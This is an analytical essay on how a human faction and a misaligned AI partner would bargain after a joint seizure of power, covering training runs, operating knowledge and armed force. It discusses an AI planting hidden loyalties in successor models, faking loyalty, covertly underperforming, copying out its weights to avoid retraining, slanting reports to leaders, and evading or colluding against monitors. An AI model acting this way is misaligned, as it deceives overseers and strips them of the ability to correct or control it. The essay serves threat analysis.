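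Ukraine did have some power to refuse. Under an agreement from December 1991, the Russian president needed the Ukrainian president's consent for a launch, though it's less clear whether Ukraine could have physically prevented one. Ukraine could certainly keep the warheads where they were, because Russia couldn't collect them without Ukrainian cooperation or an invasion.

Experts commonly thought that Ukraine would need 12 to 18 months to gain operational control. This was seriously possible because Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles and guidance systems. But Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads, and the ones it had would deteriorate without Russian maintenance. It would also have had to endure those months while Russia threatened its energy supplies and the United States withheld support. Ukraine's economy was already collapsing, and prices rose roughly a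 hundredfold in 1993.

In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send all the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling. In return it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money to help with disarmament and relief on some of its debts to Russia. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

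Holding the warheads gave Ukraine bargaining power for about two years, even though it couldn't launch them. Moscow's codes weren't decisive by themselves either, since Ukraine could probably have worked around them in time. But that would have taken a year or more, and Ukraine would have run short of money and foreign support in the meantime. Russia was under much less pressure, because it had thousands of other strategic warheads. This is why the third and fourth questions, about replacement time and endurance, often matter more than who holds what on the first day.

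The settlement was also lopsided, because Ukraine gave up something it could never get back in exchange for promises that Russia could later break. A faction that gave an AI permanent control of its keys in return for promises of good behaviour would be making the same kind of deal, and so would an AI that let the faction delete its only spare copy.

The analogy is limited because warheads, unlike model weights, can't be copied over a network, and Ukraine could pay its soldiers without them. An AI might also get past a lock, or rebuild a system without the old keys, far faster than the engineers of 1992 could have. The estimate of 12 to 18 months is therefore useful as an example of the reasoning but not as a forecast.

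### An order from someone who held neither machines nor weights

A party can sometimes withdraw an AI without holding any of the technical assets. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the government cited national security but gave the company no specific details. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

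The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Fortune (2026). The company served everyone through a shared cloud service, and The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal* reports that Anthropic turned the models off for all users rather than try to sort them by nationality. It had released Fable 5 three days earlier. LBC (2026) reported that Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

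The export controls order took effect within hours, though the government still hadn't published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) discussed its legal basis. Officials didn't have to enter a data centre or obtain a password, because Anthropic complied, and Amazon could have done the same.

This is the strongest form of formal authority, and it depended on people and companies that expected the law to remain in force. After a seizure of power, the head of government could still issue such an order, but its effect would depend on who received it. A company run by human managers might obey out of habit or fear. If AI agents handled the company's access controls, the order would reach the AI itself, which could carry it out, delay it or falsely report that it had complied.

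The shutdown also withdrew access without destroying anything. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that the controls ended on June 30, 18 days after they began. A regime would have been fine if it could manage without the models for that long, but it might not have been if it used them to pay its army.

Foreign suppliers can also have this power over a joint regime. Gunitsky's example is the United Arab Emirates, which plans to have AI agents run half of its federal government's operations within two years. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the country's giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. If the partners in a joint regime there openly split, the local faction would control the building and its guards, but the US government might decide whether either partner could keep using the AI.

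### Who shapes the next model

Training can change an AI's aims, so the next training run may be the faction's most valuable asset. The faction could use it to replace a misaligned partner with an obedient one. It can also use soldiers to stop a large training run from starting, because such runs need large data centres. But the faction can use the run well only if it knows what is wrong with the present model and can check that the next one is better.

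If AI agents do the research, they write the training programs, choose the examples and grade the results. They may also run the safety tests. The leaders read in a summary that the new model is more capable and passes every test. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have formal authority over the training run but very little real authority.

Secret loyalties are the clearest danger, and one generation of models can pass them on to the next. Forethought notes that developers can already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but that this deception is basic and easy to discover. Hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would also take a lot of technical work, so colleagues would probably notice. Automated research removes this obstacle, because an executive could have AI do all of the work with hardly any humans watching. Outside auditors might also miss the loyalty if they can't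 examine the model's internals and training data.

Forethought mostly considers an executive who gives the order and AI that faithfully carries it out, but a misaligned AI could use the same opportunity for itself. Suppose the chief executive in the invented case tells the company's agents to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. The agents could instead make it loyal to their own aims and train it to convincingly fake loyalty to the executive. The executive would find this especially hard to discover, having already removed the people who might have checked the work.

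How long a hidden loyalty survives depends on whether detection improves as fast as the models do. If each new generation brings a 30% chance that someone finds it, its chance of surviving five generations is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. If the chance of detection starts at 30% but halves each generation because the models get better at hiding the loyalty, its chance of surviving all five is about 52%. Both figures assume that whoever finds the loyalty can also remove it. In the second case, later generations would barely reduce the chance of survival, so the AI's risk of detection is mostly in the early ones. A faction that means to inspect its partner's successor should do so while people still understand how the company trains its models.

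But an AI may not be able to pass on its aims reliably. *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that, unless it simply copies a file, a parent model would have to write the new model's architecture, training program and training material itself. Training a model on its own output can make it collapse, and a complete successor would have to learn everything its parent knows. Planting a loyalty is much less ambitious than producing a complete successor, but the AI still faces a version of the problem its developers had with it, since its successor might turn out to have different aims.

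For this reason, an AI might prefer to prevent its own retraining. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), whose results Air and colleagues cite, further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In their tests, the model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The researchers designed the tests to elicit this behaviour, so the figures are weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere. The results still suggest that announcing a retraining plan to a misaligned partner could start the open break early.

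The people who can still retrain a model without the AI's help therefore become very valuable. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who sometimes chose the emperor, because rulers can't evaluate their work or replace them quickly. When Russian IT specialists began to leave the country after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the Kremlin offered them subsidized mortgages and exempted them from the draft. A regime can't tell in advance which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep all of them happy. These engineers could support the faction against the AI, or one of the faction's leaders against another.

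Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) compares a government that relies on AI trained to obey its developer's chief executive with one run entirely by foreign double agents. In the hypothetical case, the head of government commands the army but the chief executive controls the training runs. Even perfectly obedient models might obey only one of the two leaders.

The faction could use a competitor's model instead of retraining, provided that model would take the faction's side. Cotra warns that misaligned systems serving rival countries might cooperate against both governments, even if their aims differed. If the two AIs cooperated in this way, access to the second would give the faction no bargaining power.

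The most cautious choice is to train no new models and keep running the present one, or an older one that people examined before the company automated its research. This stops the AI from shaping a successor. It also leaves the regime with whatever aims the chosen model has, and at a growing disadvantage to any country whose developers keep training new models.

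## Operating knowledge, speed and the running of automated systems

The AI's main asset is the work it already does. In the invented case, agents write the government's orders, pay its soldiers and run part of the drone force, and none of the forty conspirators knows in detail how they do it. Real governments are moving in this direction. In April 2026 the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70% more than in the Biden administration's last list, according to *Essays* (2026) by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister thinks AI could replace half of the country's officials. But these numbers don't show how long a government could last without the AI, which is what would matter if the two partners openly split.

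### How running a system becomes deciding

An AI can end up deciding a great deal even if nobody gives it the right to decide. Suppose the crew of the power station that supplies one of the three data centres threatens to strike.

Several thousand reports arrive overnight, and the AI selects the dozen that the leaders have time to read. It describes the strike threat as a pay dispute, although the crew's letter also objects to the suspension of the legislature. The AI then drafts three options. The leaders can arrest the crew and risk a blackout, give in and invite more strikes, or let the AI take over the station's controls within two weeks, and they choose the third.

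Carrying out the choice involves many more decisions. The order is to automate "essential controls", so the agents decide which controls are essential, who loses access, and whether anyone can still run the station by hand. The AI then accurately reports that the strike is over and the lights stayed on, but the leaders don't learn that the manual controls no longer work. Because the method went so well, they will probably look less closely next time.

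Small distortions at each step compound. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of preserving the outcome that fully informed leaders would have wanted, all four preserve it only 66% of the time. At 80% per step, this falls to 41%. The final report probably matters most, since an honest one would let the leaders notice what had gone wrong earlier.

An analyst can look for exceptions at each step by asking whether the leaders ever learn something important from a source other than the AI or choose an option it didn't list, and whether a person has ever stopped an order halfway or gone to the power station to look.

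The faster the AI issues orders, the smaller the share its human partners can check. If forty conspirators each spent ten hours a day reviewing orders, at ten minutes per order, they would get through 2,400. If the AI's agents issue a million orders a day, that is about one in 400. A random sample of this size would reveal widespread abuse but would very likely miss a single crucial order.

Speed is less useful where the physical world sets the pace, as when a platoon is already driving to the substation.

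### Weber's dilettante

The German sociologist Max Weber described a human version of this problem about a century ago. In *Bureaucracy*, he argued that professional administration spread because it was technically superior. Trained, full-time officials are faster and more precise than amateurs, and they know the files. The political master they serve is therefore a "dilettante" facing experts, whether a parliament, an elected president or a king.

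An absolute monarch can be even weaker against his officials than a constitutional one, because he knows only what they tell him, while a constitutional king also hears public criticism of the administration. Weber cites Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees abolishing serfdom failed because officials ignored them. The forty conspirators are in a similar position. By suspending the legislature and presumably frightening the press, they have lost two of the most likely ways to find out that their AI is misleading them.

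Rulers have tried to get around their officials. In Persia, telegraph officials had instructions to report events in the provinces directly to the Shah, bypassing the local authorities. Other rulers put several experts on a council so that each would expose the others' mistakes. These methods need sources that are independent of one another. A council of five copies of the same model may give the leaders five reports with the same omission.

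Weber also gives reason to doubt that the AI would win. He points out that indispensable workers don't always have power. If they did, slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their labour. A bureaucracy also tends to work for whoever controls its top positions, so an occupying army can usually keep the officials and replace only their chiefs.

Human officials obey a new master largely because they want to keep their salaries and careers, and because others would gladly take their jobs. But a misaligned AI may not care about a salary, and replacing it with another copy of the same weights would put the same aims back in the same post. Slaves found it very hard to stop work together and survive the punishment. Copies of an AI could probably stop together quite easily, but whether they would survive depends on who controls the electricity and whether there are copies elsewhere.

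### Tiberius and Sejanus

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks an AI could take over a dictatorship much more easily than a democracy. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says an AI able to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. In an authoritarian system, it "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual." Harari considers such a takeover far more likely than a robot rebellion, and says the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

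A ruler who suspects almost everyone can become very dependent on the one adviser he trusts. Harari's *Nexus* (2024) gives the example of Sejanus, who commanded the Roman emperor Tiberius's guard. After Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri in about AD 26, Sejanus controlled much of the information that reached him. An AI that reads all of a leader's mail is in a similar position.

Yet Sejanus lost in AD 31, when Tiberius, reportedly warned in a letter from his sister-in-law Antonia, secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro. Tiberius then sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was dead by the end of the day. To remove him, Tiberius had needed one channel that Sejanus didn't control and one person who could take over the guard. An analyst should look for both in a joint regime. If every message to the leaders passes through the AI, there may be no way for anyone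 to warn them about it.

The invented case has two leaders, so the AI has to keep both convinced. They can compare what it tells them, at least when they meet in person. But one commands the army and the other controls the training of new models, so each has reason to fear the other. An AI that handles their correspondence could easily increase that fear.

Leaders can also be badly misinformed without anyone manipulating them. MediaPost's *the decline of western civilization optimized* quotes a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article by Henry Farrell and two other academics, which argued that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their own "ideologies and fantasies". A foolish decision by the faction is therefore only weak evidence that the AI wanted it.

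### False alarms and blind spots

Surveillance is one of the first tasks a new regime might hand to its AI. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for calling someone a risk. A low threshold produces false alarms, which anger innocent people and overwhelm the police, while a high one leaves blind spots that real opponents can use. The paper calls the ruler's choice between these dangers the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

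Because real plotters are rare, most alarms will be false even if the system is very accurate. If it screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right about 99% of people in either group, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would then be real. If each alarm takes an hour to check, the work would take each of the forty conspirators 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

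They could avoid this by letting the AI do the checking, but the AI would then in effect choose whom the regime arrests. It could ignore a hostile general or have a loyal one detained, and either would look like an ordinary error. During a bank crisis in Henan in 2022, Chinese officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to protest by turning their Covid health codes red. The officials didn't need a new law, because a red code already kept people at home.

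Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This seems too strong, because at 99.99% accuracy the same system would produce only about 100 false alarms, which forty people could check in an afternoon. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they argue that such accuracy would be hard to reach and keep, because people change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors. They also accept that AI is good at recognizing people the state already suspects.

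The faction has the same dilemma when it watches the AI. If agents take ten million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, the monitor produces 10,000 false alarms daily. People will soon want to raise the threshold for flagging an action, and the monitor will then miss more real misbehaviour.

Even a correct alarm has no effect unless people act on it, and those who carry out a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey, according to the summary of Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026).

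### Praetorians who write software

The discussion so far has covered only the leaders and the AI, but a ruler who replaces officials with AI still depends on the "digital praetorians", the engineers who maintain it. In *The AI Autocrat* (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2026), Gunitsky and Schneier point out that these engineers can decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them, without the ruler or the ruler's staff noticing.

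When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier suggest that such warnings will come through software in the future, and that engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay them by a few hours. They compare this with the fall of Nero, whose guard could bring him down without killing him, by abandoning him for a rival.

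If they are right, the AI's operating knowledge is partly the engineers' asset. Suppose a regime would collapse if it lost the faction, the AI or the engineers. The same averaging over orders of arrival that gave the faction and the AI half each now gives each of the three a third.

But the AI may be watching the engineers. Nagawa's *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root out officials who work slowly, leak or refuse to cooperate. If the AI writes the reports on the engineers' loyalty, it could have those most dangerous to it dismissed. Officials sometimes defeat this kind of surveillance, though. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats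 it monitored.

### When the engineers stop mattering

Gunitsky and Schneier assume that AI systems won't run themselves for the foreseeable future, though Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced they soon would. Whether the engineers still matter depends on how they and the AI would each fare without the other.

| | The engineers can restore services without the AI | The engineers can't restore services without the AI |
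|---|---|---|
| **The AI can't recover from a serious failure without the engineers** | The engineers can probably choose the winner | The engineers can bring down the regime but can't save it |
| **The AI can recover without the engineers** | The engineers can help the faction but can't paralyse the AI | The engineers no longer affect the outcome |

The third party disappears only in the bottom right cell. In every cell, recovery counts only if it comes in time.

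The best public figure on this comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The other 12% or so went through without a person. If that share rose to 90%, an AI would still complete a ten-change repair alone only about 35% of the time, assuming the changes were independent. At 99%, it would succeed about 90% of the time. So the engineers could remain important until quite late and then lose most of their importance rather suddenly.

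The 88% is an imperfect measure, however. It counts changes that people took part in, including some that might have gone well enough without them. It also comes from a company that was trying to improve its products, whereas an AI that only had to keep existing services running through a two-month break would need far fewer changes, perhaps none.

Other evidence suggests that the engineers' position is weakening. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people are still involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly.

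An outsider may not notice when the engineers are no longer needed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which specializes in testing such models, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An analyst without access to the models will usually have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the regime still pays its engineers extravagantly or has started to let them emigrate.

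### Bad work instead of refusal

An AI can withhold its labour by secretly working below its ability. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported in November that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other, a shortfall of more than a third. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

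The experiment doesn't show that the model was seeking power. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, many of which involved things like teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. It couldn't find the exact cause of the gap, and its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially none.

Such behaviour would be worryingly hard for a joint regime to detect. Suppose the faction asks its AI to design a manual payroll system that could replace the AI. A plan that takes nine months instead of six might look like a difficult project. OpenAI could detect the difference because it had matched tasks and enough staff to compare the results, but a government rarely asks for the same work twice under different descriptions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming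 harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee in general.

An unexplained delay is poor evidence of sabotage, because large government software projects ran late long before AI. Delays would be stronger evidence if they were concentrated in work that would make the AI easier to replace, while other projects of similar difficulty finished on time.

### Skills that fade

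People may become less able to take the work back even if the AI does nothing to prevent it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced it to 22.4% in the three months after.

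The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. For instance, the centres carried out far more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired doctors might miss more. Performing a colonoscopy is also very different from running a tax system. But if the effect is real, it appeared within months in doctors who had each done thousands of examinations and were still doing some without AI. Officials who have handed over a task completely get no practice at all.

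Small losses of operating knowledge could change which partner holds the decisive asset. In the earlier payroll example, the faction needed six weeks to start paying the soldiers by hand, and the soldiers would serve for two months without pay. If retirements and lack of practice raise the six weeks to ten, control of the payroll becomes decisive, even though the AI has gained no new powers and the soldiers would wait just as long. An official estimate of how fast people could take over therefore becomes less reliable the longer it has been since they last tried.

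### Another company's model

If the faction can use a rival AI, it might not need people to replace its current one. In November 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on a combined index of benchmarks from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Another model that matches the first AI on benchmarks could learn its work, but might not be able to take over right away. Much of what the first AI knows about the ministries is presumably in notes and logs, which a newcomer could read very quickly if it could get them. But the first AI may be the one keeping these records, and it could encrypt them or write them in a form that only it understands. Weber mentions Persian treasury officials who used a secret script to conceal their budgeting. Records can also be lost by accident. Schneier and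 Barath Raghavan describe an AI agent at one company that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted the company's database and all its backups.

The faction also needs the company that owns the rival AI to cooperate. In the invented case, that company took no part in the seizure, and its executives might refuse. If it is foreign, its government might forbid it to help. Still, as Gunitsky notes, rulers have sometimes preferred foreign guards. The Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard is one example. Outsiders have fewer ties to a ruler's local enemies, and a foreign AI might appeal to a nervous leader for the same reason.

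It is harder to predict which side the rival AI would take. If it is also misaligned, the two AIs might cooperate against the faction, as Cotra warns that rival countries' AIs could against their governments. The rival AI might do so, for instance, because it expects the faction to get rid of it after the first AI.

There are reasons to expect a second AI to help the faction instead. If the two AIs had different aims, no court could enforce a bargain between them, just as none can enforce one between the faction and the first AI. The second AI could also gain a great deal by exposing the first and taking its place. And even models from the same company can differ, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do.

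Suppose the faction could replace the first AI with a rival. If the rival were loyal, it would save the faction from a loss of 30. If it sided with the first AI, the faction would lose another 40, because it would have let a second opponent into its ministries. Bringing in the rival is then worthwhile only if the chance of its siding with the first AI is below 3/7, or about 43%. Nobody can estimate this chance well yet. It is presumably higher if one model learned largely from the other's output, or if the first AI chose and installed the second.

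If a regime has two models check each other's work, and they regularly report serious faults that people then confirm, the second is probably a real alternative to the first. If they never disagree, they may both be doing good work, or they may share blind spots or be colluding. Reports of minor faults prove little, since two colluding AIs could report small faults and hide the large ones.

Even a loyal replacement may later turn disloyal. Macro saved Tiberius from Sejanus, but according to the historian Tacitus, Macro had the old emperor smothered six years later.

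## Soldiers, police and autonomous weapons

Someone has to go to a data centre to cut its power. The AI can prevent this only if it has armed machines of its own or can get the soldiers to stay away. Using force involves choosing a target, giving the order and carrying it out. In the US military in late 2026, software does much of the targeting and helps with giving orders, but people still carry out most of them. Either partner could block an attack at any of these steps, so an analyst has to examine each step separately.

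### Choosing targets

The US military finds many of its targets with the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform that runs on Palantir's software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. It cites an official who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

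The military struck about 340 targets a day on average, so something other than the supply of targets presumably limited the bombing. One officer working around the clock to review 5,000 targets a day would have about 17 seconds for each.

On the first day of the war, a strike on a school in Minab killed 157 people, according to a UN mission cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry. The underlying error was apparently old-fashioned, because the site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*).

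The US command responsible for the region later tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This may well prevent similar mistakes, but the person who approves a strike then relies on AI both for the target and for the check on it. In a joint regime, an AI that kept the records could influence whom human soldiers attack without giving them an order.

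### Giving orders

People still give the orders. Steckler says US missions need approval at several levels of command. Pilots told him they waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Steckler calls this policy loose by design, since it leaves open what is appropriate.

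International promises are even looser. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December, said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". A joint regime could sincerely claim to meet either standard, because the faction's human leaders would sign the orders.

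The Pentagon is introducing AI into military planning and paperwork. Its Thunderforge project is meant to give planners AI assistance and automated workflows, according to Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the department is also testing AI to manage its classification of sensitive information. An AI that classifies documents would influence which officers can read them.

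War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, published an argument that people can't really control decisions made at machine speed. On this view, they will bundle decisions together or defer too much to the AI's recommendations, and will at best have an illusion of control. This prediction is about future wars and seems less applicable to a slow decision, such as whether to send a battalion to the capital.

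Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, expects AI to change command more than it changes weapons. He told 80,000 Hours that armies have squads, platoons and companies mainly because one person can't direct thousands of others. If AI removes this limit, an army could need far fewer officers between its leader and its weapons, leaving fewer people who might question a strange order.

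### Carrying orders out

Steckler found that in Ukraine, where armies use more drones than anywhere else, every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Some drones can continue toward a target the pilot has already selected after losing contact. AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%. But Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which strongly suggests that the drones cannot fight by themselves.

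The US military has had trouble buying even simple drones quickly. Its Replicator programme was supposed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to speed this up by putting scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by January 7 and have the command operating by October 1, 2027. Such a command needs authorization from Congress, but the memo allows the defense secretary to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each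 of the armed services will also set up its own component.

The command could matter for a joint seizure even if most of its drones still have pilots. A general with a few allies would find one headquarters easier to take over than several separate programmes, and so would an AI that runs the headquarters' networks.

### Whose orders armed machines would follow

Forethought expects competition with foreign rivals to push armies to automate before they have adequate safeguards. This would make a coup easier, because automated weapons obey whoever their software is loyal to.

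Cotra gives another reason to expect armies to automate: they will need AI to defend themselves against other countries' AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Eventually every military could depend on AI completely. If one company's models pulled far enough ahead, a government might have no adequate defence without them, even against that company.

Much of this reasoning is about how an army would become automated. An outsider judging a regime after a seizure of power can skip those steps and try to find out how many armed machines it has. The regime's dependence on those machines still matters, because a regime that fears a foreign attack may be unable to switch them off during a conflict with its AI.

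The argument about obedience also applies after a seizure, but it changes if the software has its own aims. In the hypothetical case, misaligned models flying the drones may disobey both leaders, regardless of which one holds the command codes.

But many armed machines don't run on such models. Steckler notes that today's drones mostly use narrow AI, such as image recognition, and these drones have no aims that could conflict with their pilots'. Whoever holds the controls and the keys would command them. An analyst should therefore count a machine as the AI partner's only if the AI operates it or could take it over. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. If an army had done so, its automated units might not all end up on the same side.

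### Steckler's objection

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that a rogue AI could seize military power. He thinks it would have to use some combination of three methods: taking over the army's weapons, building its own, or getting the army not to fight. The first would require the military to replace much of its current equipment. More than two million US troops operate thousands of aircraft and tanks and millions of small arms, and most of this equipment is under guard and not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. He believes AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and power grid.

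Armies also adopt new technology slowly. US nuclear command systems used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler's earlier study, published by the Carnegie Endowment, lists eight kinds of obstacles to military AI, including technical limits, bureaucracy and a shortage of factories.

A joint seizure would lower some of these obstacles. A faction that has suspended the legislature doesn't need its approval for a weapons budget, and can ignore rules on testing. Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent to reduce most of the barriers. But neither a war nor a coup would immediately produce batteries, motors or trained crews, and officers may quietly resist a change they dislike. Army units, for example, left their Shadow drones at home when they deployed because they had better equipment.

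The head of government kept the army from fighting on the day of the coup, which partly solved that problem for the AI. If the two partners later broke openly, the AI would have to keep the army from fighting without that help, and against the person the soldiers had obeyed.

Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but argues that an AI would have to overcome a great many. If a takeover needed five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it would succeed only about 3% of the time. If two of the five had already happened by the time the partners split, the chance would be 12.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, and real steps are not independent. But they show why his scepticism about whether a takeover will happen is a poor guide to who would win once one is partly complete.

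His description of the equipment is much more convincing. A tank that works without a network before the seizure will also work without one afterwards, which gives the faction an advantage as long as people are driving the tanks.

### Enforcers who don't enforce

Lian's argument that enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey is mostly about regimes already in power. However much an AI detects, somebody still has to act on the information, and police officers might arrive an hour late or let a suspect leave by the back door.

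Disobedience by soldiers and police would hurt whichever partner needs them to act and help a partner that only needs them to do nothing. The AI might identify every engineer who could help the faction retrain it, but it would need police to arrest them. The faction would have the same problem if it ordered nervous soldiers into a building that the AI's drones were defending.

An autocrat might try to overcome the problem Lian describes by watching the enforcers too. Gunitsky and Schneier think AI could deter subordinates from stalling, and could eventually replace them. Surveillance alone would still leave the autocrat dependent on people, because someone has to punish an officer who disobeys. Replacing officers with machines would end that dependence, but control would then rest with whoever the machines obey. Lian's argument is therefore strong in late 2026, when hardly any enforcers are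 machines, but it will weaken as the regime automates its police and army.

### An army that is 90% human, and one that is 10% human

In the invented case, people make up most of the army. Suppose the army has 100 equally strong battalions, and the AI partner operates all the automated ones. The answers to the four questions then differ considerably depending on how many battalions are human.

| | 90 human battalions, 10 automated | 10 human battalions, 90 automated |
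|---|---|---|
| **Who can use force without the partner?** | Mainly the faction, if it can reach its troops | Mainly the AI |
| **Who can deny it to the partner?** | The AI can disrupt orders and pay; the faction can cut off the drones' power and supplies | The faction can stop the machines only if they need data centres or human crews |
| **How long would replacement take?** | The AI would probably need years to build a comparable force | The faction would need months to train even a basic one |
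| **How long can each side last?** | Soldiers may serve for weeks without pay; drones last until power or parts run out | The faction may lose before any shortage matters |

With 90 human battalions and ten automated ones, the faction has the larger force if more than ten of the human battalions fight for it. With ten human battalions and 90 automated ones, it is outnumbered even if every soldier is loyal, unless at least 80 of the automated battalions stop working.

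Steckler reports that the best image-recognition models that can run on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions, and that models capable of reasoning are far too slow on a drone's own hardware. For now, an AI directing drones intelligently would have to do much of its computing in a data centre and send them instructions. If the human faction cut the power or jammed the signal, the drones would lose most of their intelligence and might become useless. Better chips could remove this weakness before any army became 90% automated.

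Machines also need people to keep them running. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch larger drones reliably break after about 20 launches, and somebody has to repair them. The remaining 10% of soldiers could be decisive within days if they load the weapons and change the batteries, but they would matter much less if they were ceremonial guards.

If the machines keep working, the faction has little time to find replacements, because an open break might last only a few weeks. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a new pilot of small drones needs about three months to become minimally effective, and US Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year. During the break, the police and the power station crews, if they are still human, may be more useful to the faction than what is left of its army.

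Counting battalions is a crude way to compare the partners' strength, because they would be fighting over three data centres. One loyal company already guarding a data centre could matter more than ten battalions elsewhere. But the faction would need such a company at all three, and if the army were mostly automated, the AI would probably have supplied the guards.

### Orders, pay and communications

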